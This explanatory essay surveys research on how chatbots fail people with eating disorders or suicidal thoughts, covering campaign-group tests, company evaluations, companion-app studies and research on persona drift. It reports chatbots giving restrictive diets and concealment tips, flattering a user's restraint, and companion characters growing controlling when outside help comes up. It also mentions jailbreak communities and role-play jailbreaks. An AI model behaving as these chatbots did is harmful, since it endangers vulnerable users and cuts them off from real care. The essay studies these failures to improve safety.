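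ChatGPT gave the weight-loss persona a dangerously restrictive diet plan 20 minutes after she signed up, advice on hiding her eating from her family at 25 minutes, and a list of appetite-suppressing drugs at 42 minutes. When asked about hiding meals, it first noted that wanting to do so often points to a problem with food, then explained how to do it and offered further help. The Associated Press read the transcripts and found this pattern of warnings followed by harmful detail throughout, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025).

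To get a larger sample, the researchers sent each of the 60 prompts through the API 20 times. They labelled a reply harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour, and 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) met that standard. The eating-disorder prompts had the worst results, with 264 harmful replies out of 400. According to MarketBeat's *New study sheds light on ChatGPT's alarming interactions with teens*, OpenAI acknowledged the report and said it was working on recognising emotional distress, but did not directly address the findings.

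That test used GPT-4o. In October 2025 the group gave 120 prompts to GPT-5 and its predecessor. The newer model gave 63 harmful replies and the older one 52, according to *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show* (Booth, 2025). Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues then ran 30 of the group's prompts on three newer models, 100 times each (*Beyond Simulations*, 2026).

| Model | Tested by | Harmful replies, eating disorders | Harmful replies, suicide and self-harm |
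|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Center for Countering Digital Hate | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | Stamatis and colleagues | 18% | 12% |
| GPT-5.1 | Stamatis and colleagues | 58% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | Stamatis and colleagues | 54% | 29% |

I'm wary of the exact rates. Most of the second team work for Slingshot AI, whose mental-health chatbot did better in the comparison, and they used a language model for scoring. The GPT-5.2 figures also don't fit the significance tests published with them, which imply a rate of about 72% for eating disorders. But all four models did worse on eating disorders than on suicide and self-harm, a result that doesn't depend on any one figure.

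Many of the campaign group's prompts openly asked for extreme diets or help with concealment. A teenager might well type them, and ChatGPT should have handled them better. But a competent filter could catch each of these requests from a single message, so the API test mostly measures immediate failures.

### Companion characters

Some characters on companion services are created solely to give harmful coaching. In November 2024, Futurism reporters posing as sixteen-year-olds on Character.AI found characters that other users had created as anorexia coaches. One, which had already held more than 13,900 chats, promised in its first message to make the user thin. Another told the reporters that a healthy weight they gave was too high. Character.AI's rules forbid content that glorifies eating disorders, but the company removed only some of the characters that the reporters flagged.

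In such a case, the character's creator broke the rules on purpose, and a teenager who finds the character through a keyword search can use it without having to get past the safeguards. The creator and the user can also be the same person. Graphika's *Character Flaws* describes online communities whose members help each other build characters and get past models' filters. It says that some people with eating disorders use these tools to make their own anorexia coaches. These people are in distress but jailbreak the models deliberately, so distress alone does not make a jailbreak unintentional.

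Futurism tested a character described as a comforting boyfriend, which its creator advertised as support for people with eating disorders. When the reporters talked about calling a helpline or seeing a doctor, it became more controlling and insisted that only it could help. This case is harder to classify as an unintentional jailbreak because, although the replies got worse during the chat, a mention of outside help seems to have been enough to trigger the change.

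### Why the requests look harmless

Someone with an eating disorder may ask a chatbot only about lunch, which reveals the danger less clearly than a message about wanting to die. In *Safer for Whom?* (2026), Wang, Chu, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues explain that many people experience the illness as part of who they are and its demands as personal goals, so they may not think they have anything to disclose. A chatbot can't simply refuse to discuss food, since that would treat ordinary concerns as symptoms and deny most people useful advice.

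The study gave three recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, 97 questions from an eating-disorder forum, both alone and with short invented biographies of the person asking. A model judge (a language model that scores replies) rated replies high-risk about twice as often when the question came alone. Biographies that openly mentioned an eating disorder raised the average safety score by 10 to 14 points out of 100. Many of the questions already contained the forum's jargon and showed the writer's fear of gaining weight, but the models often failed to act on these signs unless the prompt mentioned the disorder outright. The models also appeared to rely on a stereotype of who gets ill, since replies to the same question scored about 15 to 25 points lower when the biography described a heavier person.

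These results may make the models look safer than they are. A clinician who checked a sample disagreed with the judge about a quarter of the time, and in most of those cases thought the reply was riskier than the judge had.

Chatbots can give unsafe advice even in response to neutral questions. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) combined neutral or risky descriptions of a user with neutral or risky requests, and a clinician on the team rated 268 of the replies. When both the description and the request were neutral, she judged about 30% of the advice from two models unsafe, and 4% from a third. Each of these figures is based on just 23 replies, and the models were small ones from 2024. The researchers also found "food noise" in nearly all replies that gave advice. This clinical term normally means intrusive thoughts about food, but they use it for language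 about restriction, counting and good or bad foods, which is common in diet articles and which most readers wouldn't notice.

Praise is even harder to recognise as a risk. Turning down a second helping is a small achievement for many people, but for someone with anorexia it can be a symptom. A sycophantic model will readily congratulate them, which rewards the restraint.

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a week of simple lunches, then asks the next day for lighter versions. Later that week she says she felt proud of refusing cake at a friend's birthday, and the chatbot congratulates her on her discipline. Over the following weeks she asks how to fit in a run before lectures, which of her remaining dishes she could drop, and how to get out of Sunday dinner with her grandparents. The chatbot helps each time and tells her she is doing well. When she writes that she is always cold, it recommends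 a good jumper and doesn't mention that feeling cold can be a sign of undereating.

Someone training for a race could have sent any one of these messages. The change over time is worrying, because she is cutting out foods and shared meals and has begun to take pride in not eating. The congratulation on Friday probably did more harm than the recipes. It taught her that reporting restraint earns approval, and it stayed in the text the model uses to generate its next reply, which now treated eating less as success. A check that added up small warning signs over many turns would find several here.

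### How much evidence there is of gradual steering

The student is invented, and evidence about conversations like hers is scarce. The campaign group's test allows a rough comparison. In the recorded chats, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful reply. When the researchers sent each prompt alone 20 times, only 36 of them ever did. The conversation may explain the difference, but the researchers had also used pretexts in the chats whenever ChatGPT refused, and they suspected that the app's hidden instructions made it more compliant. The counts cover all three personas, so they aren't specific to eating disorders.

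One of those chats does show a gradual shift, though most of it came from ChatGPT's suggestions. The researcher asked for a weight-loss post in a style popular on pro-eating-disorder social media, then largely accepted whatever the chatbot proposed. Within nine minutes of the account's creation, ChatGPT had suggested a fictional character whose slogan celebrated not eating. A lonely teenager could follow the same path by agreeing to each suggestion, but this chat began with a request that ChatGPT should have questioned.

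*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) offers weak evidence that safeguards can fail without a long build-up. Its simulated conversations, modelled on real cases, produced a group of 4,583 replies that encouraged control over food or celebrated avoiding meals. About a third of these came at each of the study's first two crisis stages. Without the total number of replies at each stage, these shares don't give a failure rate, but they show that such replies can start early.

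In May 2026, mpathic, a company that tests models for AI developers, released a set of longer test conversations written by clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that leading models did worse on eating disorders than on suicide and missed subtle but critical clues. The test included signs of illness presented as dieting, discipline or fitness. Mpathic's chief executive, Grin Lord, told GeekWire that most people reveal their risk through subtle behaviour over time. Missing signs as they accumulate is a serious failure, but only worse advice caused by earlier messages would show that the conversation had weakened a safeguard.

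The evidence for gradual steering is therefore thinner for eating disorders than for suicide, where families have published messages spanning months and OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long chats. Chatbots gave most of the harmful eating-disorder advice on record at once or within a few messages, though that may partly reflect how researchers look for it. Wang and colleagues asked only single questions because the simulated users in their pilot drew the conversation away from the original question, and they warn that their results may overestimate safety in longer chats. To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare chatbots' answers when given Wang and colleagues' biographies, which spell out the danger, with their answers to the same question after several weeks of talk about lunches.

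## Whether safeguards weaken as a conversation grows longer

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged, against its own interest, that its safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows longer. Its example was a chatbot that mentions a suicide hotline early on but, after many messages over a long period, gives an answthat the safeguards should have stopped.

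OpenAI didn't say how long a conversation gets before safeguards start to weaken. Its example also doesn't separate the number of messages from the time they span, although a thousand messages in a weekend are different from a thousand in a year. The statement is good evidence that safeguards had failed late in conversations, but not that length caused the failures.

### OpenAI's measurements

Two months later, OpenAI published a test using long conversations, based on real-world scenarios, in which a user asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide. According to Morrin's description of the resulting graph, which covers 40 turns, the share of desirable replies from the August version of GPT-5 dropped as conversations grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable. OpenAI said its latest models were over 95% reliable in longer conversations.

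This is the most direct public support for the August statement. The graph shows the share of good replies at each length, so the decline can't come merely from long conversations containing more replies. It also suggests that the weakness is specific to certain versions of a model and that training can reduce it, since the October version largely maintained its performance on the same test.

Both conclusions are complicated by OpenAI's decision to select conversations that were likely to produce failures. If it found them by looking for places where existing models had gone wrong, the August version was bound to look bad, and a newer model would look better partly because nobody had picked the conversations for its weaknesses. If the existing models had gone wrong late in those conversations, the selection also built some of the downward slope into the test.

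The GPT-5.1 system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model, describes the company's offline tests as typically very long conversations, which OpenAI seeds with undesired replies from older models. If a model does badly at the end of such a conversation, the cause may be the length or the bad example set by the earlier replies, and a single score can't separate the two.

In May 2026, OpenAI reported that safe responses in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%, but it didn't give the starting rate. If that means the rate of safe responses rose by half, it can't have started above 67%, or it would now exceed 100%. The earlier system would therefore have failed at least a third of the time on these deliberately difficult conversations.

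This result seems to conflict with October's 95% because the two tests measured different abilities. In October the user asked for dangerous instructions, and the model had to keep refusing. The May test checked whether the model noticed that earlier parts of a conversation had changed the meaning of a later request, as with the thank-you letter to the sister. A model can be very good at refusing repeatedly and poor at noticing such changes, and only a failure to keep refusing looks like a safeguard weakening over the conversation.

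OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also addresses this harder problem, using conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. It reports significant gains for GPT-6 Astra on all of them. OpenAI tested the model both alone and with "safety context", which brings together warning signs from several conversations. Because the gains are measured against earlier models, they could mean that GPT-6 Astra holds up better late in a conversation or that it does better throughout.

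### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic published results for its Claude models in December 2025. It tested the models without the system prompt, the hidden instructions that Claude.ai normally places before a conversation. The table gives the share of appropriate responses in three tests about suicide and self-harm.

| Model | Single message with clear risk | Conversation of several turns | Taking over an older model's conversation |
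|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The drop from 97% to 56% in the top row may reflect a more demanding test as well as a longer conversation. A model can pass the single-message test by handling one plainly dangerous request well. In the longer test, Anthropic also checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions, offers resources without being overbearing, and avoids both refusing too much and revealing too much, so Claude can fail in more ways, even at the second turn. Morrin infers that these conversations ran to about 15 turns and notes that Anthropic reported overall scores instead of results for each turn, so the scores can't show when a model began to fail.

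The last column is better evidence of drift. Anthropic took real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through its feedback button, which older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. It then had a newer model continue them from the middle, a technique known as prefilling. The newer model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so changing direction is harder than starting well. The effect of a bad history varies greatly between models. Opus 4.1 changed direction about a third of the time, while Opus 4.5 did so nine times in ten, slightly better than its result in the ordinary conversations.

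Anthropic ran a similar test for sycophancy, with much worse results. Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic did not select these conversations for inappropriate replies, so many may have needed little correction. It still sees significant room for improvement, and attributes the scores to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. The two tests suggest that Opus 4.5 can recover well once the subject is suicide, but recovers poorly when the only problem is too much agreement. If so, a conversation could go badly wrong before anything in it clearly prompts the model to correct course.

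Anthropic's later system cards report mixed results. The card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports some regressions in replies to users discussing suicide and self-harm, which Anthropic says it largely addressed by updating Claude.ai's system prompt. Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 over several turns, although Anthropic found its responses longer and more detailed than desirable. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn testing but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

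Repairing a model through its system prompt is quick, and Anthropic found that it worked. But it also makes the length of a conversation matter more, because a system prompt is a fixed amount of text at the beginning of the context window, and a conversation of several hundred messages can be many times longer. To know whether the repair lasts, Anthropic would have to test it both early and late in such a conversation.

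### MIRROR-Eval and the companion apps

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbot products people use, whereas company tests mostly examine a model on its own. The evaluation, MIRROR-Eval, came out in October 2026 and is mainly the work of Singapore's media and technology regulator. It covers eight chatbot configurations: four general chatbots, the companion app Replika, and three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a therapist and a bullying cheerleader).

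A language model played six invented people, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, who write in the mixture of languages common in Singapore. Each person had two versions, one with thoughts of suicide but no specific plan, and one who was planning suicide. Each version had ten conversations with each chatbot, for a total of 960. Each conversation lasted 20 turns, apparently counting a message and its reply as one turn.

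GPT-5.4, the model judge, rated the risk in each user message on a five-level scale from none to suicidal action. It then judged whether each reply recognised that risk fully, partly or not at all. It also marked replies that showed any of nine harmful behaviours, such as validating hopeless beliefs or claiming to replace professional care, or any of seven protective ones. A protective behaviour did not cancel a harmful one, so a reply that gave a helpline number and also endorsed a plan still counted as harmful.

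| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful flags | Average harmful flags per conversation, ideation / planning |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% | 12.2 / 17.9 |
| Character.AI, bullying cheerleader | 86.7% | 14.8 / 19.7 |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% | 10.6 / 21.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 8.9 / 15.1 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 6.0 / 18.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 5.5 / 3.7 |
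| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 3.0 / 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1.4 overall |

Products differ greatly, and the difference isn't only between companion apps and general chatbots, since Grok's results resemble those of the companion apps. Referrals show a similar gap, with companion apps offering crisis resources or an urgent referral in 5.4% of ideation conversations and 17.9% of planning conversations, compared with 82.9% and 96.7% for the four general chatbots.

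Liao and colleagues call the harm from companion apps structural and "crisis-agnostic", meaning that whether an app recognised a crisis had no bearing on how safely it behaved. The label is too strong if read to mean that the crisis made no difference, because Replika's harmful flags tripled between ideation and planning, and those of the best-friend character doubled. Shaming also became rarer, while glorifying suicide, helping with a plan and giving instructions became more common. Gemini and GPT-5.5 instead became safer when the user was planning, presumably because a stated plan is easier to recognise.

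However, none of this is evidence of drift. Ideation and planning were separate conversations, so the difference between them reflects what the user said, not how long the conversation had lasted. The judge labelled every turn, but the paper doesn't report flags by turn number, which would show whether replies got worse as a conversation went on.

The totals allow a rough estimate of how many replies were harmful. In the conversations that Liao and colleagues reproduce, the judge put up to three harmful flags on a single reply. At that rate, the best-friend character's 21 flags would cover at least seven of its 20 replies, which is too many to be a late lapse by a chatbot that had behaved well until then. Most of the harm is probably "structural", and a remedy aimed only at long conversations would leave most of it in place.

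One case does involve length, though it concerns a filter and not the model. In a planning conversation with the best-friend character, Character.AI's content filter interrupted only at turn 18, long after the danger had become explicit. The conversation then resumed, and the judge found the next reply harmful as well. A filter that blocks one message without changing later replies gives very little protection to a user who continues the conversation.

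### Conversations that worsen by stages

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, by a team at the MIT Media Lab, is the largest study that reports results by stage, and it found nearly the opposite of what OpenAI warned. The team started from 18 reported cases of harm involving chatbots and varied the person's age, sex and income to produce 2,160 scenarios about suicide, depression, anorexia, addiction, psychosis and homicide. Four models responded to every scenario, producing 157,054 pairs of messages and replies, or about 18 per conversation.

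Every conversation began with one or two messages of ordinary talk, then moved through clinical stages of increasing severity, with three to five messages per stage. GPT-5-mini, used as a judge, rated whether each reply improved the person's situation, worsened it or made no difference. The table shows the share of replies rated as improving it.

| Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 (homicide only) |
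|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.4% | 86.7% | 89.4% | 93.0% | 92.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 53.9% | 63.7% | 67.8% | 51.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.9% | 44.3% | 46.1% | 48.5% | 21.8% |
| Euryale (a role-play model) | 26.0% | 26.4% | 26.3% | 26.8% | 7.2% |

Three of the models improved over the first four stages of the conversation. Euryale, which people often use for companion characters, stayed flat on this measure, while the share of its replies that made things worse rose from 55% to about 60%. Comparing the fourth and fifth stages exaggerates the drop at the end, because the fourth stage averages five subjects and the fifth includes only homicide, which was among the hardest subjects throughout. The suicide conversations had only three stages, so the last two columns don't include them.

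The most natural explanation is that the later messages were more alarming and therefore easier to recognise. If length also weakened the safeguards, the clearer signs of danger more than offset that effect. Transluce's finding that newer models did less well when the signs were unclear supports this explanation. A person who cheerfully mentions a bad night's sleep may be more likely to get a poor reply than one who states a plan, even if the plan comes fifteen messages later.

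Two features of the study limit what we can learn from it about gradual steering. GPT-5 had written all the user's messages in advance, so a harmful reply could not make the simulated person more hopeless or change what they wrote next. The judge also read only the scenario and the latest exchange. The researchers left out the rest of the conversation so that earlier replies would not influence the judge's view of the current one, but this meant the judge could miss a reply that was harmful only because of something said ten messages earlier.

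### Four explanations for a late failure

When a chatbot fails on the hundredth reply, at least four things could be responsible, and they call for different repairs.

Safeguards may weaken simply because a conversation is long. As the text grows, a model may use any one part of it less reliably, including its instructions and a warning near the beginning. Morrin cites an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which models performed worse over several turns than in one, and uses the term "context rot" for the decline in performance as the input grows. That research concerns general performance, not safeguards. If length alone were the cause, a refusal would weaken as much after a hundred messages about gardening as after a hundred about despair.

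Severity may also rise with length. People who are getting worse tend to ask for more dangerous things later in a conversation, so a safeguard can appear to have weakened when it would have failed on the same request at the start. In MIRROR-Eval, where length was fixed, companion apps and Grok did considerably worse as severity increased, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini did better.

A long conversation also gives a chatbot more chances to fail. Suppose that 1% of its replies are bad, as likely at the third reply as at the three-hundredth, and that each failure is independent of the others. The chance that any one reply is acceptable is 0.99. The chance that 100 in a row are acceptable is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

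0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.37, or about 63%.

A chatbot with a 1% chance of failing on each reply would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a conversation with ten replies. Someone comparing whole conversations would therefore find long ones far more dangerous for the user, even though the safeguards had not weakened. By his parents' account, Adam Raine and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, which means about 325 replies from ChatGPT. At that rate, even a chatbot that failed once in a thousand replies would have about a 28% chance of failing at least once on any given day.

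The assumption that failures are independent matters a great deal here. If nine conversations in ten were perfectly safe and the chatbot failed on 10% of its replies in the tenth, the average failure rate would still be 1%, but only about 10% of 100-reply conversations would contain a failure, and those would contain about ten each. MIRROR-Eval's results look more like this clustered pattern. GPT-5.5 received an average of 2.1 harmful flags per conversation. If those flags had been scattered at random, about 88% of its conversations would have had at least one, but only 48.3% did. Some of the clustering arises because one reply can receive several flags and because some of the invented people were harder to answer than others. Flags would also cluster if one bad reply made the next more likely.

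The fourth explanation is a changed relationship between the user and the chatbot. After weeks of confidences, nicknames and agreement, the conversation contains a pattern that the model tends to continue, and the model may move away from its trained assistant character, a process called persona drift. On this account, safeguards weaken because of what the earlier messages contain, not how many there are, so twenty intimate turns could weaken them more than two hundred practical ones. Opus 4.1's trouble with taking over an older model's conversation supports this explanation, because the history Anthropic supplied included the kind of replies that set such a pattern.

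OpenAI's graph shows that extra chances can't fully explain the August version's decline, but it doesn't rule out the other three explanations. The lawsuits don't distinguish among them either, as Alice Carrier's case shows.

An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by sending the same request at different points in different conversations. Researchers would send it after 10, 100 and 500 turns of neutral talk to test the effect of length, and after the same numbers of turns of warm, personal talk to test the effect of the relationship. To test the effect of severity, they would send it after a short conversation that had become very dark. They would measure how often safeguards failed in the reply to that request alone, so that longer conversations got no extra chances to fail. If safeguards failed equally often after 500 turns of neutral talk and 500 turns of personal talk,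 companies could concentrate on making models handle long inputs. If they failed only after the personal talk, limiting the length of chats would be a crude remedy, because the problem would start with what the chatbot had been saying.

### What simulated users and model judges can miss

Nearly all of this evidence depends on language models at some stage. It would be unethical to put real people through these conversations, and slow and expensive to hire actors for 960 of them, so there is good reason to use models. The weaknesses of this method particularly affect findings about conversation length.

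Simulated users run out of things to say in long conversations. When Liao and colleagues tried conversations of 10 to 30 turns, most had settled by about the fifteenth, so they stopped at 20. A real person comes back the next day with a new quarrel, a sleepless night or a changed prescription. Simulated users are also usually instructed to get steadily worse, so severity and length rise together and the researcher can't tell which one affected the model. Real crises come and go. Somebody may mention suicide on Monday, talk about football until Thursday and then return to the subject indirectly. A steadily worsening script doesn't test whether a chatbot remembers the first mention.

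A model judge also makes errors, and these add up over a conversation just as the chatbot's do. If a judge wrongly flagged 3% of good replies, about 46% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one false flag. That is close to the share of conversations in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 received any harmful flag (48.3% and 46.7%). Such errors wouldn't explain GPT-5.5's average of 2.1 flags and could hardly explain the companion apps' results, but they make the share of conversations with any flag a poor measure of how safe the best products are.

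Six experts reviewed MIRROR-Eval's definitions and mostly approved, but they did not check the judge's labels against the conversations. Only two thirds of them agreed with the original definition of "substituting professional care", which the researchers then revised. This was also the harmful behaviour that increased most in companion apps between ideation and planning, from about 2 flags per conversation to nearly 6. The researchers acknowledge that some of the difference between the stages may reflect the judge's sensitivity to more explicit language. A judge that is stricter about darker subjects can make a chatbot appear to get worse even if its behaviour hasn't changed.

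The scoring rules can have a similar effect. The Character.AI characters fully recognized risk in 62% to 88% of ideation conversations, but in only 17% to 28% of planning conversations. Under the rubric, a conversation loses the top grade if the chatbot misses a single message about planning or action. Such messages should be rare in the ideation version, so some of the drop comes from the rule. Claude Sonnet 5's recognition score also fell, from 100% to 76.7%, though it remained the least harmful product tested.

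Human graders would help, but the clinicians OpenAI consulted often disagreed about what a good reply was. Graders would also need far longer conversations. Even if each of the 40 turns in OpenAI's graph was a message and a reply, the whole test would cover about an eighth of one of Adam Raine's busiest days. Morrin proposes checking short tests against longer, realistic conversations and asking users to donate their transcripts, which would be linked, with their consent, to their health records. The health records matter because people in very different states of mind can write almost the same words, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

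## How emotional disclosure shifts the model's persona

Model judges and human graders can score only what a chatbot writes. Researchers with a copy of the model can test persona drift more directly by also measuring what happens inside it as it writes. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found in *The Assistant Axis* that emotional conversations can move three models away from their trained assistant character, even when the user isn't attempting a jailbreak.

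A model can leave its character because it learned many others first. In the first stage of training, it learns to continue all kinds of text, from novels to forum arguments, and so to write as almost anyone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a Llama model at this stage completing a sentence about the American president in 2006. The model gave the right name, then continued with unrelated scraps of web text. Later stages, called post-training, teach the model to answer as one helpful character, which Lu and colleagues call the Assistant. Lambert credits training on human preferences with making the answers warm and engaging. Warmth is therefore part of the trained character, so a kind reply to a distressed person is not in itself a sign of drift.

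### Turning a character into a direction

A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called an activation. Each activation depends on the text up to that token. Just as two numbers give a position on a sheet of paper, an activation gives a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the activations for replies that share some quality tend to lie in the same direction, researchers can use that direction to measure the quality.

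Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters in three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles, including an editor, a jester, a ghost and a hive, and five instructions for playing each one, with help from Claude Sonnet 4. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, such as what it thinks of people who take credit for others' work, which produced 1,200 replies per role.

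A model judge sorted the replies into those fully in the role, those partly in it (where the model still identified itself as an AI) and those that didn't adopt it. The team discarded the last group. For each role, they averaged the activations over all the tokens in the remaining replies, keeping full and partial performances separate. These averages are the role vectors. They also averaged the activations from the model's answers to the same questions when it had neutral instructions or none.

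The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

axis = average activation of the ordinary Assistant − average of the vectors for fully played roles

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and the Assistant's average were (4, 3) and the roles' average (1, 3). The difference is (3, 0), and scaling it to a length of one gives the axis v = (1, 0). We can find where a new activation h = (2, 5) falls on this axis by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results: 2 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 2. This is the projection of h onto v, written ⟨h, v⟩. The Assistant's average projects to 4 and the roles' average to 1, so a reply at 2 is closer to role-playing. The 5 doesn't affect the projection because it measures something unrelated to the axis, perhaps the subject of the conversation.

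The researchers had evidence that this direction was not just a product of how they defined it. They looked for the direction along which the role vectors differed most, without using the Assistant's activations, and found a similar one in all three models. Consultants and evaluators lay towards one end, with the Assistant almost at the extreme, and ghosts and hermits lay towards the other.

The axis also affects what a model writes. The researchers tested this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the axis to the model's activations as it runs. When steered away from the Assistant end, a Qwen model playing a software debugger gave itself a human name and more than ten years of professional experience. Steering towards the Assistant end reduced harmful replies to deliberate jailbreaks that tell the model to play a villain. It also made versions of Gemma and Llama without post-training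 describe themselves more often as therapists and consultants. Emotional support therefore seems to belong to the Assistant end, which makes the results for therapy-like conversations more surprising.

### Which conversations move the model

To measure drift in conversation, Lu and colleagues had another language model play the user. They wrote five user profiles for each of four subjects (coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI) and gave each profile 20 topics, making 100 conversations per subject. Each conversation lasted up to 15 turns, where a turn apparently means a message and its reply. One simulated user was a perfectionist graduate student who writes late at night, when no therapist is available, about feeling paralysed by a supervisor's minor criticisms.

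All three models stayed near their usual position in coding conversations. They mostly did so in writing conversations too, although Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because users asked for particular creative voices. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved the models well towards the role-playing end. This pattern held whichever of three models played the user, though philosophy moved Llama further than therapy did.

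A user doesn't have to be in crisis for an emotional disclosure to lead to drift. The paper's example is a message from someone whose hands shook badly in a pottery class. The message contains nothing that a classifier for suicidal thoughts should flag.

The simulated users may have exaggerated the effect. Their instructions said the role-play was meant to evoke "interesting persona behavior", although the main priority was to write like a person seeking help. The simulated coding users had the same instructions, so the instructions can't easily explain why the models drifted in therapy conversations but not in coding ones. But they make it harder to say how far a model would drift in a real conversation about a supervisor's criticism.

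A low position on the axis may also partly reflect style. The researchers averaged over every token in a reply, and a paragraph about grief differs from one about Python in many ways besides the character that seems to be writing it. A good counsellor's replies might score low too. If so, some movement along the axis would be normal in any decent conversation about feelings, and only part of it would be concerning.

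### Why the latest message matters so much

One of the study's results counts against the idea that each sad message wears down the model's safeguards a little until they fail. Lu and colleagues converted each of about 15,000 user messages into numbers that represent its meaning. They used these numbers to predict the model's position on the axis in its next reply, and also tried to predict how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

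The user's latest message predicted the model's position well, with an R² between 0.53 and 0.77, but it barely predicted the change in position, with an R² of only 0.10. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

Invented scores for a short conversation show why this matters. In the middle column, the position depends only on the latest message and is 10 after a practical question and 4 after a disclosure. In the right-hand column, each disclosure lowers the position by two points, and nothing raises it again.

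| User's message | Position if the latest message determines it | Position if each disclosure wears it down |
|---|---|---|
| Practical question | 10 | 10 |
| Disclosure | 4 | 8 |
| Disclosure | 4 | 6 |
| Disclosure | 4 | 4 |
| Practical question | 10 | 4 |

In the middle column, the position is the same after every disclosure, so the first one lowers it by six points and later ones don't change it. In the right-hand column, every disclosure changes the position by two points, so it could be 8, 6 or 4. The real results look much more like the middle column. This also fits how a chatbot works, since it calculates each reply afresh from the text.

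The result doesn't rule out gradual wear from earlier messages. The analysis apparently pooled all four conversation topics, so it may have succeeded partly by distinguishing coding messages from emotional ones. Within therapy conversations alone, the latest message might predict the position less well. Between 23% and 47% of the variation also remained unexplained, and earlier messages might account for some of it.

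Drift can still build up over a conversation, because each user message depends on the exchange that led to it, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a woman writes that she hasn't slept since her partner left, and the chatbot answers like an intimate friend. Her next message is likely to be more personal than anything she would tell a customer-service assistant. That message draws a more intimate reply, which invites her to confide more. Even if the model's position depended only on the latest message, it would fall steadily because the messages were becoming more personal.

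Adam Raine's case may include an example of this effect. According to his parents, ChatGPT suggested to him that his brother knew only part of him. If Adam believed this, he had a reason to confide more in the chatbot and less in his brother, and his next messages would have continued the effect.

If the latest message matters this much, changing the subject should bring a model back to its Assistant persona, and in one test it did. The researchers told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice. They then asked ordinary questions, such as how an amateur investor should do research, and its position gradually returned to the Assistant's range. When they then asked for help with a fake passport, it refused in half of the attempts.

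In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found a similar reversal in another part of a model. They identified a direction in Gemma 3's internal representations that separates true answers from false ones. After a conversation about whether the model was conscious, true and false answers about its consciousness had swapped positions along this direction. When the researchers replayed an argument between two copies of a model, the direction flipped back and forth with each change of side. They interpret this as the model playing whichever role the conversation calls for, without any lasting change in its knowledge.

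The same experiments show that earlier messages do matter. The questions were identical at each point, so only the preceding conversation could have changed how the model represented the answers. The model got 99% of general science questions right with no prior conversation and 95% after the conversation about consciousness, but its accuracy on questions about consciousness fell from 86% to 36%. If the same thing happens in conversations about despair, a chatbot could come to accept as fact a user's claim that nobody would miss him while still answering chemistry questions well. A developer who tested it with general questions at that point would not detect the problem.

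Starting a new chat might not help much if the user's first message is as desperate as the last one in the old chat. Researchers could test this by taking the final message from a conversation in which the model's persona drifted, sending it alone to the same model, and comparing how far the persona shifts in each case. The difference would show how much the earlier messages add to the final message's effect.

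### From a changed persona to a harmful reply

A shift along the axis is a safety problem only if it makes harmful replies more likely. To test whether it does, Lu and colleagues had a model answer harmless questions in the 275 roles, which produced 2,750 openings. They recorded the model's position on the axis, then followed each opening with 440 harmful requests, such as one for ransomware tactics, each in a separate conversation.

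The further a model was from the Assistant end after the opening, the more often it complied with harmful requests. The correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52 depending on the model, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies. Models near the Assistant end hardly ever complied. Further away, compliance depended on the character the model was playing. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

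Leaving the Assistant character can lead to harm but doesn't always, and the outcome depends largely on which character replaces it. With a lonely user, the replacement is more likely to be a devoted friend or lover than a demon. Such a character might refuse every request for ransomware but still agree that nobody else understands the user. A test based on criminal requests would miss that kind of harm.

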